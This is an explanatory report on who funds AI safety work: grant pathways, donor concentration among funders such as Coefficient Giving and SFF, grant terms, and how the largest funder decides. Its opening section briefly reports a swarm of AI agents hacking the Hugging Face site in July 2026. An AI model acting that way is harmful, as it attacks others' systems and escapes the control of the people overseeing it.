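# Who pays for AI safety: donor concentration, small donors and the finances of the organisations that depend on them

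## How money reaches an AI safety organisation

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, whether through misuse or through people losing control of them. The companies that build the systems do some of this work themselves and pay for it like any other expense. Most of the independent work happens in charities, university centres and small research groups that depend mainly on donations, and a few very rich people supply most of the money. Their money usually passes through advisers, foundations and grantmakers before it reaches the people doing the work. A grantmaker is any body that decides where donated money goes, and it may own none of the money it distributes.

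### What the organisations do

Technical research groups test AI models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to keep them under control. Redwood Research, for example, designs safety measures meant to work even if a model tries to get round them. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two key outside groups that OpenAI brought in, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

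Governance work concerns the laws, standards and institutions that apply to AI. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the field's largest funder, has included in this category drafting government policy in enough detail for officials to debate it, safety policies for AI companies, and technical groundwork such as security standards. Communications work uses journalism, video and campaigning to inform or persuade the public about AI risk.

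Field-building brings people and institutions into AI safety through courses, fellowships, events and shared offices. By October 2025, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had taught more than 4,500 people online, and MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, reported that 80% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving, which funds both groups, gives these figures in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Field-building overlaps with direct work, since a trainee who writes a useful paper has also done research. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy expects many grants to do some of each.

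Hardly any AI safety work has a paying customer. Epoch AI, which tracks the growth of AI models and the computing power behind them, publishes its data for anyone to use, and Coefficient Giving notes that there is often little commercial incentive to produce such data. Berger and Oehlsen argue more generally in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that safety matters enormously to society but firms have comparatively weak commercial reasons to invest in it. Berger has a stake in this claim because he runs Coefficient Giving and wants other donors to join, but it fits how these groups are funded. AI companies sometimes pay them, though an assessment of a company's models is less credible when that company has paid for it. The groups that do find customers tend to sell products with ordinary commercial buyers. Theorem, which builds tools to check that AI-written code is correct, began as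 a research nonprofit and is now a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator.

### One gift, from donor to recipient

If BlueDot gives an engineer a grant to leave her job and retrain in AI safety, much of the money probably came originally from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. They are the ultimate donors, the people whose money it was before any grantmaker handled it. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and leave most of the finding and evaluating of grants to the staff of Coefficient Giving, which they also help to govern.

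Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory kept by the donation platform Manifund. BlueDot acts as a regranter, receiving large grants and making small ones, in this case up to $200,000 for a person changing career. BlueDot asks applicants what difference the money would make, but does not require them to prove that they could not change career without it (*Career Transition Grants*).

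Coefficient Giving has also passed down the power to decide who gets funded. It used to run its own career-transition programme. In May 2026 it began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot, but told applicants that it would keep the final decision. In September it handed the programme to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. Money from Moskovitz and Tuna now passes through both organisations before it reaches the engineer.

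Nobody can trace a particular dollar all the way, because money from different sources mixes at each stage. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, and Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

Other donors take a shorter route. Some hire or consult an adviser, who proposes grants for them to accept or refuse. Others pay into a pooled fund, whose managers choose the grants. The difference matters when donor and expert disagree, because only an advised donor can turn down a particular grant. Good Ventures, for example, sometimes declines grants that Coefficient's staff think outstanding, and Coefficient then offers them to someone else.

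### Whose name is on the cheque

The body that pays is often neither the donor nor the grantmaker. Most of the Coefficient staff who investigate grants work for a company, Coefficient Giving LLC, that generally pays none of them. As Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains, the awards come from a variety of entities, among them a public charity, a separate organisation called the Action Fund, the Good Ventures Foundation and several donor-advised funds. (The reasons for having so many lie mostly in American tax law.)

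A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives money to the host charity, takes any tax deduction at that point, and later advises the host on where to send it. The host legally owns the money and may refuse, but it almost never does. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* puts the approval rate for its recommendations at over 99%. One host, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, requires written reports from some grantees. Coefficient advises them to spend as little time as possible on these, because the reports are for the host's legal compliance and Coefficient's own staff typically never see them. Anyone who traces these grants by the payer's name will therefore find a community foundation, even though Coefficient chose the grantee and someone else provided the money.

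Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. First, an investigator talks to a promising group and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, an investigation follows, which typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for a complex or multi-year commitment. Senior staff then approve or refuse the grant, usually within a week or two. If they approve it, the entity that will pay does a legal check. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits, 40 for nonprofits elsewhere, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. After that, the investigator checks in, commonly every six months.

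In total, a routine grant to an American charity took about two to four months, and a complicated one to a foreign university could take nine. Coefficient Giving has since removed some steps. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) highlights a $10 million grant for a new mathematics institute, approved 12 days after the first conversation. A group too new to have charitable status can take money through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers it for the group.

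### The terms of a grant

A general support grant goes to the organisation as a whole, which may spend it on rent, salaries or projects conceived after the money arrived. A project grant, also called a restricted grant, pays for a specified piece of work. Most of Coefficient's awards have a start date and a termination date, and the grant does not cover costs incurred before the start date. A grantee must ask its programme officer before changing a project substantially. It must also return any restricted money it has not spent or formally committed by the termination date, unless it gets an extension.

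Coefficient also limits indirect costs, the overheads that belong to no single project, to 10% of direct costs at universities and usually 15% elsewhere. A group funded only by such project grants would have at most $15 for its accountant, office and fundraising for every $100 of project work, and it could not keep any leftover money as a reserve. General support gives an organisation a runway, the time it can keep operating on money it has or can count on. Some funders have made general support the norm. *Request for Proposals, Effective Careers*, a Coefficient call that closed in April 2026, offered unrestricted support by default and project grants as an option.

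The length of a grant matters about as much. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* listed $200,000 to $2 million a year, over one to two years, as the typical range for a first grant. When a grant nears its end, Coefficient investigates again, focusing more on what the group has done since the last award. Renewals can be faster than first grants, but if one takes the usual two to four months, an organisation on one-year grants spends between a sixth and a third of each year not knowing whether it will be funded for the next.

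Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on AI risk, general support in a series of short commitments. After one large project grant in 2015, FLI received separate grants of $100,000, $100,000, $250,000 and $100,000, the last for 2019. The strongest groups now get much longer commitments. Epoch AI's latest renewal is $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four, and Redwood has more than $70 million over two years.

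A multi-year award can also be a series of one-year grants. FLI's 2015 awards to researchers mostly ran for up to three years, but FLI issued them one year at a time because of how it received its money. Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) concluded from grantees' feedback that true multi-year grants would have made it easier to plan work and hiring and to get universities to approve the plans.

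### The main funders

Manifund profiles the bodies that matter most to an organisation looking for money in late 2026:

- Coefficient Giving, by far the largest, spends mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money and finds most of its grantees itself.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, funds what it calls AI resilience.
- Longview Philanthropy advises major donors and runs some funds of its own.
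- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems.
- The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises yearly rounds, long with the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and since 2026 with Moskovitz's as well.
- Lightcone Commons, new in July 2026, runs rounds on a similar model for several donors at once.
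- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is a multi-donor fund for gaps that need filling quickly.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds academic research.
- The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, backs individuals and young organisations.
- The Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, makes early-stage grants and takes donations from the public.
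- Manifund lets anyone give to a project directly, or to a "regrantor" who chooses for them.

The listed funders outnumber the fortunes behind them. Moskovitz's money, for example, reaches the field through Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons. When one of these bodies funds another, the same dollar can appear in two sets of accounts.

### How the money grew, 2014 to 2019

The sums in the field's first years were very small by today's standards. In February 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes giving based on evidence, published a count. It found that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all the work in 2014, and spent $1.75 million between them.

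The first big gift followed a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk promised FLI $10 million for research, and FLI invited proposals. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and 37 teams won about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Money was already passing from donor to regranter to recipient. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) announced £1 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, through FLI, for a joint project of the two universities.

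FLI could use only $6 million of Musk's money in that round, and had to spread it evenly at $2 million a year for three years. Funding a one-year project would leave money in the later years that FLI could not easily place. Open Philanthropy judged that these limits would leave good proposals unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. In its review two years later, it reported that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff before its money arrived, and that six of those eight had gone fairly well. Many three-year projects had budgets averaging around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. The reviewers had also grown more worried about researchers who relabel work they would have done anyway as safety research.

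By then Open Philanthropy was giving on a larger scale. It had started as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2016 it moved AI risk to near the top of its priorities and gave $5.5 million to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, its biggest grant to the field at that point. CEA estimated that the whole field spent $6.56 million that year. Smaller channels opened in 2017, including the Long-Term Future Fund and a grants programme that Tallinn financed at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

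| Year | Estimate at the time | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending, including company teams |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
| 2017 | $9.09 million | The same, as a forecast |
| 2019 | $40 million | Gifts from donors in effective altruism |

The last figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and 80,000 Hours is its careers charity. The two series are not directly comparable. CEA called its forecast for 2017 "a very loose guess", and $2.1 million of it was AI companies' spending on their own staff. 80,000 Hours left the companies out, averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over three years and guessed the rest. These differences in method are unlikely to explain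 all of the fourfold rise.

In the same estimate, 80,000 Hours put all giving to AI, biosecurity, other long-term causes and the movement itself at about $120 million, and guessed that donors other than Open Philanthropy supplied $30 million of it. Open Philanthropy therefore gave roughly three-quarters of the total, though its share of AI safety funding alone may have been higher or lower. Five years later, after the FTX Future Fund had opened and closed, Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety still came from Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy.

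## How much is given, and by how few

Manifund's funder bulletin lists what each of the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and will probably give in 2026. In the 1 November 2026 edition, the figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are "best guesses based on public info", and the guesses for 2026 vary a lot in quality, so the last column gives the basis for each.

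| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected 2026, $ million | Share | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% | Its own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% | Stated maximum for all its causes |
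| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% | Plan in a job advertisement |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% | Result of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% | Private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% | Ten months of grants, scaled up to a year |
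| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% | A €50 million pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% | Ten months of grants, scaled up to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund (in 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% | Money its predecessor had left |
| **Total** | **566.2** | **100%** | **1,852** | **100%** | |

### Measuring the concentration

A funder's share is its giving divided by the total. The largest share is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the rest is divided among other funders. In 2025, the other 28% could have come from one foundation or a hundred.

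The effective number of funders takes every share into account. To calculate it, square each share, add up the squares and divide one by the result. The answer is 1 if one funder gives everything and 8 if eight funders give equal amounts. A value in between is the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. (Competition authorities use the sum of squares, under the name Herfindahl index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.)

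For 2025 the sum is:

0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + 0.026² + 0.018² + 0.011² + 0.002² ≈ 0.54

Eight funders gave money that year, but the field was about as concentrated as if slightly fewer than two equal funders had paid for everything (1 divided by 0.54 is about 1.85).

The same steps for 2026, with thirteen funders, give:

0.540² + 0.135² + 0.108² + 0.054² + 0.054² + 0.035² + 0.024² + 0.022² + 0.011² + 0.006² + 0.005² + 0.004² + 0.002² ≈ 0.33

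One divided by 0.33 is about 3.0.

Squaring gives large shares far more weight than small ones. Coefficient's share alone produces 96% of the 2025 sum, so a mistake about it could change the result noticeably, but one about Manifund or Schmidt Sciences would hardly matter.

Concentration is expected to fall because the other funders' combined giving rises faster than Coefficient's. Coefficient's giving rises about 2.4 times between the two columns, while the other funders' rises from $157 million to $852 million. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million makes up more than a third of that $695 million increase. Without it, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62% and the effective number 2.4.

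The effective number of three funders describes the whole field, and a typical organisation may have a different number. One group might get all its money from Coefficient, for example, and another all of its money from SFF.

### How far the 2025 figures could be wrong

Manifund got its $409 million figure for Coefficient by adding the grants that two Coefficient funds list publicly. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists $324.3 million for 2025. The GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly, lists $85.0 million, some of which has little to do with AI. But Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million, more than the first fund's whole list, so some AI grants must be missing from that list.

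The public lists also change after the year ends. Over two weeks in September 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a count of giving in effective altruism, thought that year's data were too noisy to judge the trend, because so much depended on when each funder published. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database is missing about 123 grants, worth $4.9 million, that the fund has made since 2017, although the database and the fund's payout chart agree for 2025.

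The table omits some 2025 giving. It has no figure that year for Astralis, which distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Manifund excludes the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.08 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) $35 million, by contrast, overstates its giving to AI safety, because not all of it went to AI. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1.5 million for SecureDNA and $754,000 for SecureBio, two biosecurity projects. The $35 million also includes $9.7 million in matching pledges, which recipients collect only if other donors give. If recipients failed to raise the outside money, SFF's total would be up to 28% lower.

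Double counting of money that passes through small regranting bodies adds little to the totals. Coefficient's grants to BlueDot can appear in two rows, as can the $1.75 million that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through its Manifund account in 2025. Deleting Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund entirely would lower the 2025 total by only 1.3%, and deleting those two and BlueDot would lower the 2026 total by 1.2%. Overlap among the larger funders could matter more. Coefficient connects its donors with pooled funds, including Longview's, and outsiders cannot tell whether both organisations count the same gift.

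| Change to the figures | Total, $ million | Coefficient's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 as listed | 566 | 72% | 1.85 |
| Coefficient at its own figure of $351 million | 508 | 69% | 2.00 |
| GCR Opportunities Fund left out | 482 | 67% | 2.08 |
| $30 million for Astralis and $7 million for FLI added | 603 | 68% | 2.09 |
| 2026 as listed | 1,852 | 54% | 3.03 |
| OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million | 1,732 | 58% | 2.76 |
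| The four next-largest funders give half as much as expected | 1,527 | 65% | 2.24 |
| Longview gives $350 million | 2,002 | 50% | 3.30 |

None of the changes to the 2025 figures brings Coefficient's share below two-thirds or raises the effective number much above two. The 2026 result is much less certain because it depends on several large forecasts.

### How much of the 2026 money is real

Coefficient's $1 billion figure looks solid, although its two funds had publicly listed only $287 million for 2026 by mid-October. Coefficient reports committing $352 million to its AI portfolio in August alone, and said in September that it was on track for more than $1 billion over the year. The grants missing from the public list include Redwood's award and Coefficient's largest ever in AI safety, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

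Coefficient expects its AI grants to pass $1 billion without counting biosecurity, which it reports separately and which had received more than $150 million by September. Manifund's source for the $1 billion is a post about Coefficient's work on catastrophic risks in general, which would include biosecurity.

In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to create organisations that could use large sums later.

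The forecast for Longview's giving in 2026, by contrast, fell. In July Manifund expected about $350 million, a figure it got by doubling the growth in Longview's published total over the first six months of the year. By November the forecast was $200 million, taken from an old hiring page. Longview now promises only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025, when it directed over $75 million across all its causes.

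The OpenAI Foundation is the largest uncertainty. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its programme on biological and cyber threats, model safety and young people. By 1 November it had published no list of these grants, so outsiders cannot check how much of the money went to work that other funders would recognise as AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) does name all 163 nonprofits that share $50 million from a different programme. The foundation's total for 2025 was zero, and Manifund's $250 million is therefore an estimate of grants that may not have been made yet.

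Macroscopic's "up to" $100 million also has to cover animal welfare and its work on reason and democracy. Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60 million by August, but that total may include money it has raised and not yet granted.

The funders also count different events as giving. Coefficient reports commitments, SFF reports recommendations, and Manifund reports donations through its platform. These amounts can differ widely. According to Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication that Manifund cites, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million across all its programmes by late September and had paid out nearly $200 million.

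Multi-year grants also make a year's commitments differ from that year's spending. Epoch AI's three-year award and Redwood's two-year one add $138 million to the year's commitments, but if the two groups spend the money evenly, they will use about $58 million of it a year. Organisations' budgets therefore did not necessarily triple in 2026, even though commitments rose from $566 million to $1.85 billion. Commitments could also fall sharply in 2027 without any group losing income.

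### Counting the people behind the funders

Moskovitz gives through three of the grantmakers in the table, so an organisation may have three funders and still depend on one donor. Counting by ultimate donor corrects for this, as far as the data allow.

SFF's 2026 main round is the clearest case of donor concentration. Of the $63.13 million recommended, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million, or 46%. Tallinn was the only donor in 2025, when the round still offered an alternative to Moskovitz's money.

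It is harder to tell how much each donor is giving to Lightcone Commons. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, tentatively listed the first-round donors when he launched it in July. The list included about $5 million from Moskovitz, $10 million from Tallinn if others matched it, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors combined, and about $2 million from each of two existing funds. Habryka then expected a round of $15–25 million. The forecast has since grown to about $45 million, and the site no longer gives amounts for Moskovitz or Tallinn, so outsiders can't tell who supplied the increase.

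With the $29 million and $5 million added to Coefficient's $1 billion, Moskovitz and Tuna would account for 56% of the 2026 total, compared with 54% for Coefficient alone. Treating the three amounts as coming from one funder lowers the effective number of funders only from 3.0 to 2.9.

The money that Coefficient directs for other people matters more, and it pulls the estimate down. Coefficient does not publish how much of 2025's $200 million from other donors, about a fifth of its giving across all causes, went to AI. The possible range is therefore wide:

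- If none of it did, Moskovitz and Tuna provided 72% of the AI safety money in 2025.
- If AI received its proportional part, about a fifth of Coefficient's AI money came from others and the couple's share was about 58%.
- If all $200 million went to AI, their share was about 37%.

The effective number of donors can't be calculated exactly because most donors' shares are unknown. Longview does not break its giving down by client, and Astralis reports only that "well over a dozen donors" contribute and none dominates. But a maximum can be calculated by counting Moskovitz and Tuna as one donor and Tallinn as another, and treating every other donor as vanishingly small. In the proportional case, the maximum for 2025 is 3.0. The number could reach about 7 only if all of Coefficient's outside money went to AI and came from a great many people. Coefficient's partnerships team advised just over 20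 individual donors on AI safety in October 2025, so the true figure is probably well below 7.

For 2026, even the overall split at Coefficient is unavailable. Smith reports that it was on track to give $2 billion across all causes, and that Moskovitz and Tuna have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given since it began. If outside donors again provide a fifth of its AI money, the couple's share of the 2026 total, including SFF and Lightcone Commons, would be about 45%. The couple, the OpenAI Foundation and Tallinn would together account for 61% of everything in the table. If outside donors provide none of Coefficient's AI money, the three would account for 72%.

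These calculations count every pledge and forecast as paid. They also assume that none of the couple's money reaches Longview, Macroscopic or the other funds by an unpublished route. If some does, the couple's share is higher.

### Other estimates

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models future donations from the AI companies' wealth, using a much lower baseline of $220 million for "strict" AI safety in 2025. This figure cannot cover the whole field as Manifund defines it, because Coefficient alone committed $351 million. It might cover mostly technical research, on which Coefficient spent $157 million that year, up from $46 million in 2024. If the two figures share a definition, Coefficient's share of this narrower field was 71%, almost the same as in the wider one.

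Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants that goes back about two decades. *Announcing Trace* reported that the database held $2.8 billion in grants from over 700 funders when it opened in August 2026. By 1 November the total had reached $3.5 billion. The $700 million added in under three months exceeds the bulletin's total for 2025, so much of it may be older grants newly entered rather than new giving.

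The same organisation compiles Trace and the bulletin, drawing on many of the same public lists, so Trace is not an independent check on the bulletin. Manifund cautions that AI assigns most of the cause labels and may get them wrong, and that totals are guesses for funders that do not report any. The two sources also sometimes disagree. Trace estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund will give $25 million in 2026, while the bulletin's figure is $40 million. Trace itemises only 9% of that fund's giving to date.

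### The comparison with climate

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving argued that AI safety was underfunded by comparing it with climate change. Donors gave roughly $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, which Coefficient estimated was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

Dividing the climate figure by 20 implies that AI safety received between $450 million and $750 million in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the figures for individual funders. Coefficient committed $168 million to its AI work that year, SFF distributed $41 million across all its causes, Longview directed at most about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million. These total about $245 million, and the funders missing from that sum would have had to give another $200 million to reach the bottom of the range. Coefficient may have used a broader definition of AI safety.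 Under a narrower definition, climate received roughly 35 to 60 times as much as AI safety, so the estimate of 20 is too low.

Coefficient's ratio fits 2025 better. The 2023 climate figure is 16 to 27 times Manifund's $566 million. It would be only five to eight times the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, assuming that climate giving has not changed since 2023. Coefficient's argument was reasonable at the time, but anyone who repeats the ratio at the end of 2026 will probably overstate the gap by a factor of two or more.

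The comparison also doesn't show how much AI safety should receive, which depends on how serious the risk is and how much good another dollar would do. Climate work differs in that governments and companies pay for most of its practical measures.

### What companies and governments spend

Manifund's table leaves out the AI companies' spending on their own safety staff and computing. The Centre for Effective Altruism's count of the field's early years included it, so the old and new totals do not form a continuous series. Anyone making a comparable estimate today would have to guess how many employees work on safety, what they earn and how much computing power they use. They would also have to decide whether making a commercial model refuse dangerous requests counts as safety research or product development.

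The companies' outside commitments are easier to find but just as hard to classify. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a programme of AI tools, training and technical help for operators of critical services in the United States. Its stated value is more than half the total of the 2026 table. But much of it is help in kind, and it protects power companies and hospitals from attackers rather than funding research into whether AI systems are controllable. In October Nvidia promised British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents, which is closer to the field's usual subject, but the commitment does not cover salaries.

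Governments often fund AI safety work jointly with companies and donors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs an alignment research programme with £27 million from several partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also contributes, so Manifund's table already includes part of this funding. In the United States, the federal agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund university research on AI interpretability and control through the AI Forge programme, with awards of about $1.5 million.

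The AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with over $10 million, also combines company and philanthropic money. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid for it together with Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and two other foundations. Adding company and government money to the philanthropic total would require splitting funds like these by contributor, and the British institute's programme publishes no full breakdown.

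A broader definition of AI safety would also bring in more philanthropy. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) offered $10 million for community projects on AI in education, work and the arts. Such grants concern AI's effects on society, but few of the funders in the table would count them as AI safety. Including them would reduce Coefficient's share, but a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would still have no more places to apply.

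## How the largest funder chooses its grants

Coefficient Giving's choices affect almost every organisation in AI safety, because it directs more than half of the money expected in 2026. Its staff choose the grants, but Moskovitz and Tuna decide which kinds of work their money can fund, and they have used that power more openly since 2024.

### Who decides

Good Ventures has no grantmaking staff. It reports that in 2023 it paid for $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended and about $4 million of grants in other areas that interested it. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* described Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who founded Good Ventures, as the main funders of both Open Philanthropy's grants and its operations.

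Tuna and Moskovitz also sit on the boards of the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving LLC, and Tuna chairs both. The foundation's only other board member is the investor Divesh Makan. At Coefficient Giving, the couple hold two of the four seats, and the others belong to Alexander Berger, the chief executive, and Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of GiveWell.

The couple rely heavily on the staff day to day. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, Tuna said that for years she felt closer to global health than to AI. She came to share her colleagues' urgency by watching AI improve and trusting the people who knew the subject best.

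Manifund counts 217 staff at Coefficient, 119 of whom work on grants, including 43 in AI teams. Emily Oehlsen, the president, has overseen the AI work since March 2025. Separate teams fund technical research, governance work and field-building. Another team, which Claire Zabel started in 2025, plans for the possibility that transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives within a few years. Caleb Watney joined in 2026 to oversee Coefficient's work on American AI policy.

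### How a grant begins

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient, described where grants come from. Some start as proposals, often in reply to an open call, and the investigator may reshape them. Others are renewals, where staff press the best performers to grow. Staff also create new grantees by identifying something the field lacks, headhunting a founder and helping the organisation get started. Muehlhauser's examples of gaps include a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

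Coefficient Giving has moved towards creating new organisations, although this takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and it closed one open call to free staff for this work. Berger defended the choice in the funder's annual letter of March 2026. He wrote that many of its best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder, and that a new group can absorb much more money later. He also warned against funders treating grantees almost like subcontractors. That risk is greater with a funder this large, because a founder who disagrees with it about what the field needs has few other places to raise the same sum.

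Every proposal has to meet a minimum standard. In principle, the last dollar Coefficient spends in each programme should do about as much good as the last dollar in any other, and a grant that would do less doesn't meet the standard. For AI safety this comparison depends on judgement, because nobody can measure how much a grant reduced the chance of a catastrophe. The investigator therefore asks what the group would do with different amounts of money, what could go wrong and how the group would respond. Staff also record predictions about a grant's main results and check them later.

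Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that the AI staff often disagreed about which grants met the standard for funding and had never settled these disputes by majority vote. Certain senior staff can make small "discretionary" grants from a dedicated pool without the usual approvals.

### Where the donors said no

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. The work it dropped made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures said that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin", because each new area took time and energy from its leaders. It also said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

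*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* noted later that year that neither organisation had published a list of what it had dropped. In the forum discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger's post about the decision, a commenter listed wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, digital minds and gene editing. A reply added that some of the affected work was on AI. Digital minds research is the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Berger described it as an area his staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures did not plan to fund, so calling it a withdrawal is slightly misleading. Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy.

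Moskovitz gave a more personal explanation in the same discussion, where his comments now appear as anonymous because he deleted his account. He wrote that every cause took some of his energy, and that this was harder to bear when he lacked conviction. He was willing to put up with anxiety about political retribution for work he believed in, but he had not been persuaded that insect welfare deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. He said he had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much".

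Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, gave a harsher account in the Aceso Under Glass podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He thought that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around late 2023. He claimed that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they would propose a project only if it was *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation. Habryka was not neutral, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding most of Lightcone's programmes. The host called the episode one-sided; Open Philanthropy declined to appear but sent a written response. Moskovitz had already accepted part of the criticism in 2024, when he took Habryka's word that his decisions were having a chilling effect on the staff and said he had not intended it.

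Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving's leadership conditionally approves get paid, and Coefficient attributes most of the exceptions to grantees who asked to cancel or postpone. But a grant that Good Ventures would refuse may never reach conditional approval. Habryka argued in 2024 that staff consider whether any donor will pay for a grant before they decide whether to investigate it. If he is right, this figure doesn't show most of the donors' influence.

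Muehlhauser replied that his team regularly found other donors for grants outside Good Ventures' limits. The two also disagreed about how much money those donors had. Habryka put Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced at 95% or more. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) reports that other donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Habryka meant to exclude gifts that donors would have made without advice, so his figure is compatible with Berger's only if many of the other donors' gifts were of that kind.

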